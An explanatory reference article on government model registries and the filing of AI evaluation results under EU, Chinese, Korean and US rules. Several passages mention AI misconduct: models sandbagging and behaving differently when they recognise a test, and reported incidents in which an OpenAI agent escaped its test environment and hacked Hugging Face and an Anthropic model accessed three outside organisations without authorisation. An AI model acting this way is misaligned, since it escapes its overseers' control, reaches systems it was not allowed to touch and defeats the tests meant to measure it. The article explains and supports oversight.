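# Reporting AI evaluation results to government through a model registry

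## What a model registry is and why it would hold evaluation results

A model registry is a government database of advanced AI models. The companies that develop the models must file specified information about each one, such as its maker, its size, the computing power used to train it and the results of tests on its abilities and safety. A public body, the registry office, receives, stores and reads the filings. Software engineers also use the phrase for a private catalogue in which a developer keeps track of its own training runs, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in its 2024 review of AI regulation.

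Proposals for model registries focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The same model may draft a contract, repair software and explain a chemical reaction, so a government cannot judge its risk from one intended use, as it can for the software in a medical device. There is no clear boundary between frontier models and other models, and each law defines them differently.

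Officials also have few means of studying these models. A regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and public science helps to predict how it will perform. But hardly anyone outside a few companies can afford to rebuild a frontier model, and developers keep their methods as trade secrets. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a problem of "legibility" to the state, meaning that governments know mostly what developers have chosen to disclose. She has argued since 2023 that registration is the remedy.

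### Evaluations and their kinds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability evaluation, testers try to get the model's best possible performance. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, ran one on two of OpenAI's strongest models in 2026. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help and by routes that the network's builders had not planted. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed each time. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is a measure of ability and gives little evidence of what a member of the public could get from the released product.

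A safeguard evaluation leaves a model's protections on and tests whether refusals and filters stop misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute ran safeguard assessments on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, alongside benchmark tests and simulated attacks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act as its developer and users intend. In a simple example from Hadfield, an auditor sends a chatbot a prepared set of prompts to estimate how likely it is to encourage a user to self-harm.

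Red-teaming is less structured. Experts use any method they can think of to make a model cause harm or break its rules. For example, they might test whether it makes a biological weapon easier to develop. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required developers to report the results of such tests.

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Many of these studies address the worry that a model could help an untrained person with bad intentions cause harm. The Machine Herald (2026), quoting that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An uplift study measures that kind of help directly.

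### Informing, asking permission and publishing

A registry requires the developer to inform the government, while a licence requires the developer to get permission before going ahead. The usual model for licensing is nuclear power, where a reactor's developer needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes. The same paper proposes that AI developers argue that a model is safe to release before they begin to build it. A system card, by contrast, is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer makes public at release. The developer largely chooses what goes in it, though legal requirements are beginning to apply. New York's statute on frontier models, in force from January 2027, requires developers to publish certain information and lets them do so in a system card, with redactions for trade secrets and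 security, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

American proposals from 2026 differ on whether the government should only receive information about models or also decide whether they can be deployed. Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* emphasizes that the evaluator could not block a deployment under the federal framework OpenAI published in June.

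The distinction between registration and licensing is also harder to maintain in practice than to define. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how one could lead to the other. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. Even a plain registry resembles licensing if the law forbids the use of unregistered models, since an office that can suspend a registration can take a model off the market. Hadfield counts this "off-switch" among the advantages. The two still differ because a licensing body can stop a release by doing nothing, whereas a registry office must find a reason to act against a model that its developer has duly registered.

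### The 2023 proposal

The idea of a national registry for frontier models took shape in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) started from the problem that governments did not know what AI companies were building or which safety tests they were running. Only the companies knew, and each could only guess about its rivals. Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president and had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

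Under the proposal, governments would set up registries for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. The American registry would be in a secure office of an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy. Developers would have to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and "known capabilities", but they would keep the model itself and its data files. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and a deceptive or inadequate filing would lead at least to de-registration.

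Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their proposal with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which would have put details of such models into a public database and attached further duties to them. They wanted a confidential registry, to protect trade secrets, with no other substantive requirements for the time being. Licensing might follow for some uses, such as running a power grid, and registration would lay the groundwork for it. They also expected most developers to comply, and the few who evaded such a light requirement to draw the attention of law enforcement.

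The phrase "known capabilities" provides little basis for a duty to report evaluation results. The 2023 text mentions safety tests when describing the problem but does not list them among the things to disclose. By 2026 Hadfield was describing the same proposal more fully, as covering the tests a developer has run on a model's behaviour and safety and whatever the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks. A much longer design came between the two.

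### The 2024 design

Hadfield and three other researchers published a full blueprint for that design in September 2024, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a registry four purposes. First, it should let governments monitor what leading models can do and what risks they carry. Second, it should help authorities enforce rules by showing which models a rule covers and whom to contact about them. Third, it should support new regulation, because lawmakers could target models with a particular capability instead of AI in general. Fourth, it should build expertise in the civil service, since officials who have to read the filings will learn to judge them.

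Evaluation results matter to all four, and to the third most of all. McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures it could make possible: licences, compulsory audits, tiered access to powerful models and mandatory off-switches. A developer who reads that list may well doubt the assurance. Their defence is that registration would gather evidence before a government set binding standards. They argue that licensing works in mature industries, where people understand the risks and the remedies. AI safety testing has not reached that point, so a government that set binding standards now would be enforcing rules whose effects it did not understand.

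Hence the governing principle, which is to ask for little. Each item must serve one of the purposes, and most of it should be information that the developer already holds. The main entries are:

- the developer's identity and contact details;
- how open the model is, its size, and a high-level account of its architecture;
- the computation and data used in training, with general information about hardware;
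- security measures, and how the developer monitors the model after release;
- the model's functions;
- the methods and results of whatever evaluations the developer has run, with no particular test prescribed.

The registry would exclude the location of data centres, which could help a saboteur. McKernon and colleagues also leave the sources and copyright status of training data for later, because they expect a lot of resistance.

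Developers would register a model before its public release, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. In the report's judgement, quarterly updates would put constant pressure on companies and add little about safety, while yearly updates would leave entries out of date. AI capabilities can advance quickly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. A markedly stronger model would need its own filing before release, without waiting for the next half-yearly check, which is for changes to models already on the market, such as weaker security or a new channel of access.

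The registry would be enforced mainly through customers. Any business that uses a model above the registry's threshold would have to verify that the model is registered or face a fine, much as banks must check who their clients are and employers must check that a recruit may work in the country. The office would give each model a unique identifier and run a public search page so that businesses could check, but the rest of the entry would stay confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to matter mainly between companies. A phone maker that builds a model into its products will want the contract to guarantee that the model is registered, whereas prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money. Hadfield later suggested that a buyer's software might check the registration each time it calls the model, so that a suspension would take effect almost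 at once.

The report backs up the customer's role with fines on the developer. The fine would be either a share of annual turnover or a fixed daily sum, and would rise with the gravity and frequency of the offence. The report favours a share of turnover because a fixed sum large enough to ruin a university team would be negligible to a large company. It gives no percentage for AI, but cites as a precedent the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration, which was 4.6% of the company's turnover.

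Of the two levers, the report gives rather too much weight to the first, the duty on buyers. Customers can see whether a model is registered, but they cannot see a confidential entry to check whether it is complete or true. The duty therefore gives developers a reason to file something, but only penalties on developers affect what they file. Evaluation results are the part of an entry most at risk of being incomplete or false. Suspension is also hard to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone may hold a copy and there is no single point at which to cut off access.

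The United States had no AI-specific registration regime when Hadfield restated the case in early 2026. New York's law will create part of one. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file their identity and ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, so the register will cover developers rather than test results. Cuéllar has worked on a related approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which he wrote with Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes how California leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check it.

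### What older registers do with safety data

A register can support extensive regulation, as it does for chemicals in the EU. Under the REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply its identity, uses, safety data and toxicological findings. The agency and the member states then evaluate the submissions. Substances of high concern need a special authorisation, and the EU can restrict dangerous ones throughout its territory. The public can see how the agency classifies and labels a chemical, but its full composition and manufacturing process remain confidential. McKernon and colleagues borrow this split between public and confidential information for AI, but leave out the authorisation requirement.

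Medical devices in the United States show a more modest use of a registry. Manufacturers register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration and list their products, and another database records each device's unique identifier, name, model and version. Reports of injuries and malfunctions go into a separate system. The identifier lets officials connect a run of accidents to one version of one product. The 2024 design allows for the same link between registered models and a future database of AI incidents.

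Both comparisons make AI reporting look a little stronger than it is. REACH obliges companies to supply toxicological information, so the agency can act if any is missing. Under the 2024 design, a developer that ran few tests could lawfully report little. Testing methods are also less established for AI. A drug company, as Hadfield observes, can draw on existing knowledge of which risks to look for and how to run and analyse a clinical trial, whereas red-teaming is largely improvised and changes with every generation of models.

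### Why results differ from the other entries

Evaluation results describe what a model does, whereas most registry entries describe how its developer built it. Size, training data and computation matter to a registry office because they tend to rise with capability, and McKernon and colleagues treat them as stand-ins until better capability tests exist. But on the estimates they cite, the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months, so the same computation figure indicates a more capable model each year.

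An evaluation can test for dangerous capabilities that can't be identified from a model's parameter count. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own rules and delayed public access, according to the news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026).

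The drawback is that an evaluation result depends heavily on who measured it. Two people who count the operations in one training run should get similar totals, and the 2024 design sets margins of error accordingly, at 10% for a model's size and training computation and 5% for the amount of training data. It sets no margin for evaluation results, and it is hard to see how it could, because a score has no true value apart from the test that produced it.

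The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra through three sets of hacking tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in one set, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. It averaged 59% on another set. On the third, a set of short, well-defined tasks, it solved 20 of 22 at least once. A developer could truthfully enter any of these results in a box marked "cyber capability". Because the third set counts a task as solved after a single success, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten scores the same as one that never fails.

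Evaluation results also depend on the test setup, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which the testers run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's simulated network in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An official who finds only "12 out of 12" in the registry would overestimate what the public version can do to a defended company.

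Evaluations can just as easily understate a model's ability. Testers will do this if they put little work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning or computing time to bring out the model's full ability, and a developer keen to release has little incentive to try harder. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says they can change their behaviour in response. Even an honest and careful filing may therefore describe behaviour that appears only during testing.

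## Filing in the European Union, China and other countries

Developers file evaluation results with a public body in both the European Union and China. The European rules cover only the most capable models. The developer chooses most of the tests, explains the results at length and may release the model without waiting for an answer. China's rules cover a wide range of generative AI services, which must reach fixed pass marks before they open to the public. South Korea has had a lighter duty since January 2026.

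### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal category closest to frontier models. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

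A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, so the first filing may come before the model exists. Developers can know this early because they reserve computing power well before training ends, according to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*.

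A developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. The notices and the list amount to a small model registry, although neither has to contain test results.

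### What Article 55 demands

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the rules on these models, so it serves as the EU's registry office. The Act does not require developers to file results routinely. Routine filing, with set content and deadlines, comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate and voluntary document.

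### The Model Report

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part on systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this part. Signatories commit to writing a Safety and Security Model Report, which is the EU's version of an evaluation report but covers much more than evaluations.

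In the Model Report, the developer must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also describe how it decided to release the model and whether independent evaluators influenced the decision. The developer must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks and add any it finds.

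On evaluations, the Model Report must contain:

- all results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, with a description of the tests, the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
- a comparison of the scores with human performance, where a human baseline exists, and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any single run that shaped the developer's view of a risk;
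- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the model is fully elicited;
- the access, time and other resources that in-house testers and independent evaluators had;
- any available reports by independent evaluators, or the reason why there were none.

The random samples are probably the most useful item for an official who doubts a score. Five samples can reveal a lenient grader, or a model that failed only because a tool broke, but they are too few to re-estimate the result of a test with several hundred tasks. The AI Office can ask for many more.

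The chapter prescribes no particular test or pass mark. Each developer defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Two developers can therefore file complete reports on the same risk that use different tests, tiers and ideas of what is acceptable.

### How the developer must test

The rules on elicitation are the chapter's main protection against results that understate a model's ability. Testers must bring out at least as much of that ability as potential misusers could. They must also give the model the tools and surrounding software they expect users to give it, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

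This is a sensible standard because it ties the effort in a test to a real threat. A developer that worries about criminal hackers cannot run a quick trial with a bare chatbot and report that the model failed. But the developer also decides how capable those hackers are, which weakens the standard. An official should check that the report includes that judgement, and ask for it if it doesn't.

Test teams need expertise in both AI and the risk being tested, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Under the chapter, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods.

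Three standards of quality apply. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and no test questions in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For the British institute's simulated network, that would mean disclosing the missing security team and the accidental head start. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

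These rules apply to the full assessment that a developer must complete before release. Developers also run lighter, often automated evaluations during training and after release, at trigger points they set themselves. These lighter evaluations do not have to meet the same standards.

The full assessment requires testing by independent evaluators as well as by the developer's own staff. The evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or take direction from its management, and they need the same kind of access and resources as an in-house team. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but it must treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications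 and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal.

### The exception for "similarly safe" models

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model, which the chapter calls the safe reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full process, including submission of a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, as it would know its own product, and have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

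The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- there is no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

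A model that qualifies needs no independent evaluator for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update, but must still file a Model Report justifying why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The exception reasonably saves effort on small or slightly altered models, but it gives developers an incentive to score low on benchmarks they run themselves, because a low score helps to free them from outside testing. Developers must allow a safety margin for measurement error, but the chapter gives no figure for it. An official who receives a claim under this exception should therefore first check that both models were tested with the same setup and elicitation effort. The official should also look more closely at models released before July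 2025, because they can serve as references without ever having gone through the full assessment.

### Deadlines and submission

The developer must give the AI Office access to the full Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with redactions only where national security laws that bind the developer require them. It must finalise its general safety framework, which sets out its risk tiers and procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then share the framework within five business days.

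A developer acting in good faith may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it files an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the case for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but does not have to include the detailed evaluation results. The public may therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

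A developer must update the report when it has reason to think that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a jump in the model's abilities or the development of a better test. If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to finish them. The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

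At least every six months, developers must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market. The chapter exempts "similarly safe" models, models that have not changed since the last report, and models that the developer will surpass with a more capable release in less than a month. Leading developers release models frequently, so the last exemption could apply quite often.

Developers send all their filings to the European Commission through EU SEND, its secure platform for documents. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists what they should submit there: notices of models with systemic risk, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, safety frameworks and Model Reports. Deadlines for incident reports range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

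### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The signatory list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to Model Reports. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

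A developer that does not sign the Code still has duties under the Act, including evaluating its models and keeping the results on file. It must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and should send the AI Office a report on how it intends to do so. The full guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. Because it has not committed to the Code's format, random samples or six-monthly updates, its results will be harder to compare with a signatory's.

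Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks and restrict access to a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), a regulation of July 2026 sets the procedure for the Commission's own evaluations, including access to models through their programming interfaces.

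So far the AI Office is known to have used only the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

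In October the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

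The incidents also exposed a possible gap, because the deadline for a Model Report depends on when a model reaches the market, but a dangerous model may do harm while its developer is still testing it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers disagree. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout development, but this does not require them to file a Model Report before release.

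No public account has appeared of how many Model Reports have been filed, how complete they are or whether the AI Office has sent any back. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For now, officials elsewhere who want to copy the European system have to rely on its rules, because its results aren't public.

### China's two filings

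China has run an algorithm registry since March 2022, longer than any other major government. The registry began with the recommendation systems that choose what people see in news feeds and online shops. The rules apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which covers most services where the public can read or post content. The developer files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing gives the developer's name and the algorithm's type and field of use, and includes a self-assessment of the algorithm's security. The regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the service must display. Part of each entry is public.

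Generative AI services face a second, much more demanding procedure. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. In practice, a developer applies to the regulator's provincial office before launch. The application includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the developer's set of test questions.

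The regulator's tests come from a technical document of February 2024 known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its general approach in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. They range from content that violates "core socialist values" through discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of personal rights to inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It sets these pass marks:

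- **Training data:** at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable to human reviewers, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass automated checks.
- **Generated content:** the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Questions the model should refuse:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
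- **Questions the model should answer:** the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more. These questions touch on subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

The developer may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. Officials then question the model through test accounts, and the provincial office passes the case to the national regulator. Officials can require changes, and the service does not open until the filing goes through, so the filing works as a licence in practice. The regulator counted 302 services that had completed it by the end of 2024. An application that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

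Chinese developers all report against the same percentages, which makes their results somewhat easier to compare than European ones. But each developer writes its own questions, and an easy set will produce a high score. The official test compares services more fairly because it uses the regulator's own questions.

The two systems also measure different things. Most of the Chinese tests are what this reference calls safeguard evaluations, and they concentrate on forbidden content. TC260-003 tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for those dangers. A model could meet every Chinese threshold without anyone measuring how well it can hack a network. A European Model Report would have to address that ability, but could leave out most of what the Chinese regulator wants to know.

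China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article that calls for AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article itself adds no new test to the filing.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a process for handling safety incidents. They must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the form of the submission to a ministerial notice and does not list particular evaluations, so test scores reach the ministry as part of a broader account of risk management. A developer that defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised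 a grace period of at least a year before collecting fines.

Australia has no comparable duty in force. In December 2025, its government set aside an earlier plan for mandatory guardrails, and its legislation on AI standards was still a proposal in 2026.

The table sets out the main filings side by side.

| Filing | Recipient | Trigger | Content on evaluations | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
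| EU notice of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | More than 10^25 operations in training | None required | Two weeks after reaching the threshold or learning that the model will | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office | A request from the AI Office | Test methods and results | Set in the request | As above |
| EU Model Report (Code signatories) | AI Office, through EU SEND | Release, material change or six months for the most capable models | All relevant results, methods, elicitation, random samples and outside reports | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates within five business days of approval | None under the Code itself; fines as above for breaching the Act |
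| China's algorithm registry | Cyberspace Administration of China | Launch of a service that can influence public opinion | Security self-assessment of the algorithm | Ten working days after launch | Warning, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| China's generative AI filing | Provincial office, then the national regulator | Plan to open such a service to the public | Self-assessment against pass marks, with the test questions | Before launch | Order to correct or suspend the service; fines under other laws |
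| South Korea's risk management results | Ministry of Science and ICT | More than 10^26 operations in training | Results of risk assessment and reduction | Set by ministerial notice | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order, after a grace period |

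## Filing in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal AI law requires developers to file evaluation results with a federal office. The binding duties come from state laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to publish their results. The confidential filings to the state cover incidents and the risks of models that developers use internally. The federal government tests some models under voluntary agreements, and a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce federal filings.

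### The 2023 executive order

The federal government briefly required some developers to report test results. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed very well, or could with slight changes, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

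The Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, lists what companies had to report under the order:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-teaming, with any steps the company had taken to improve them;
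- other information about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore had to explain its interest in AI safety in military terms. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries might use.

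The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence suppliers, sent a first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Major developers and computing providers had sent their first answers by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act keeps these answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the red-teaming results were.

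### The proposed quarterly rule

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the January survey as a pilot. The new procedure would have had these steps:

1. **Notice.** A company would email the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Large computing clusters had a threshold of their own.
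2. **Questions.** The bureau would reply with detailed questions on at least the four subjects in the executive order. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer.
3. **Corrections.** If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, as many times as it took.
4. **Follow-up.** The company would have seven days to answer any further questions that clarified its answers, and could ask for longer.
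5. **Later quarters.** A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had filed, they would have averaged about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

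On red-teaming, the bureau asked whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain biological weapons, and whether it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The bureau also asked whether a model could copy itself or use software tools to influence real or virtual events. Like the registry design that McKernon and colleagues published the same month, the rule did not prescribe any tests.

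The procedure's best feature was that officials wrote the questions. If a company reported that its model had failed a hacking test, an official could ask how many attempts the model had made and which tools it had, and expect an answer within a week. The procedure's weak point was that its deadlines were set by the calendar instead of the model's release, so a company could give notice on 15 April and release the model in early May, before its answers were due.

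The bureau never issued a final version of the rule, so it never took effect. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which the bureau also uses to survey other industries. A later administration could send AI developers a new survey under the Act if Congress keeps renewing it.

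### What developers publish in California

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a smaller developer's report only has to cover practical matters, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer, defined by its revenue, must add summaries of:

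- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to meet its own safety framework.

A developer can put all this in its system card. It does not have to send the report to the state, so an official who wants to track evaluation results from California has to collect them from company websites.

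The duty covers only results that bear on catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

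This definition leaves out a lot of what developers test. A model that encourages a user to self-harm would fall outside it. So would a model that helps a human hacker write malicious software for an attack the hacker supervises, because the clause on expert help does not mention cyber weapons. Many developers publish results on both subjects, but SB 53 does not require them to.

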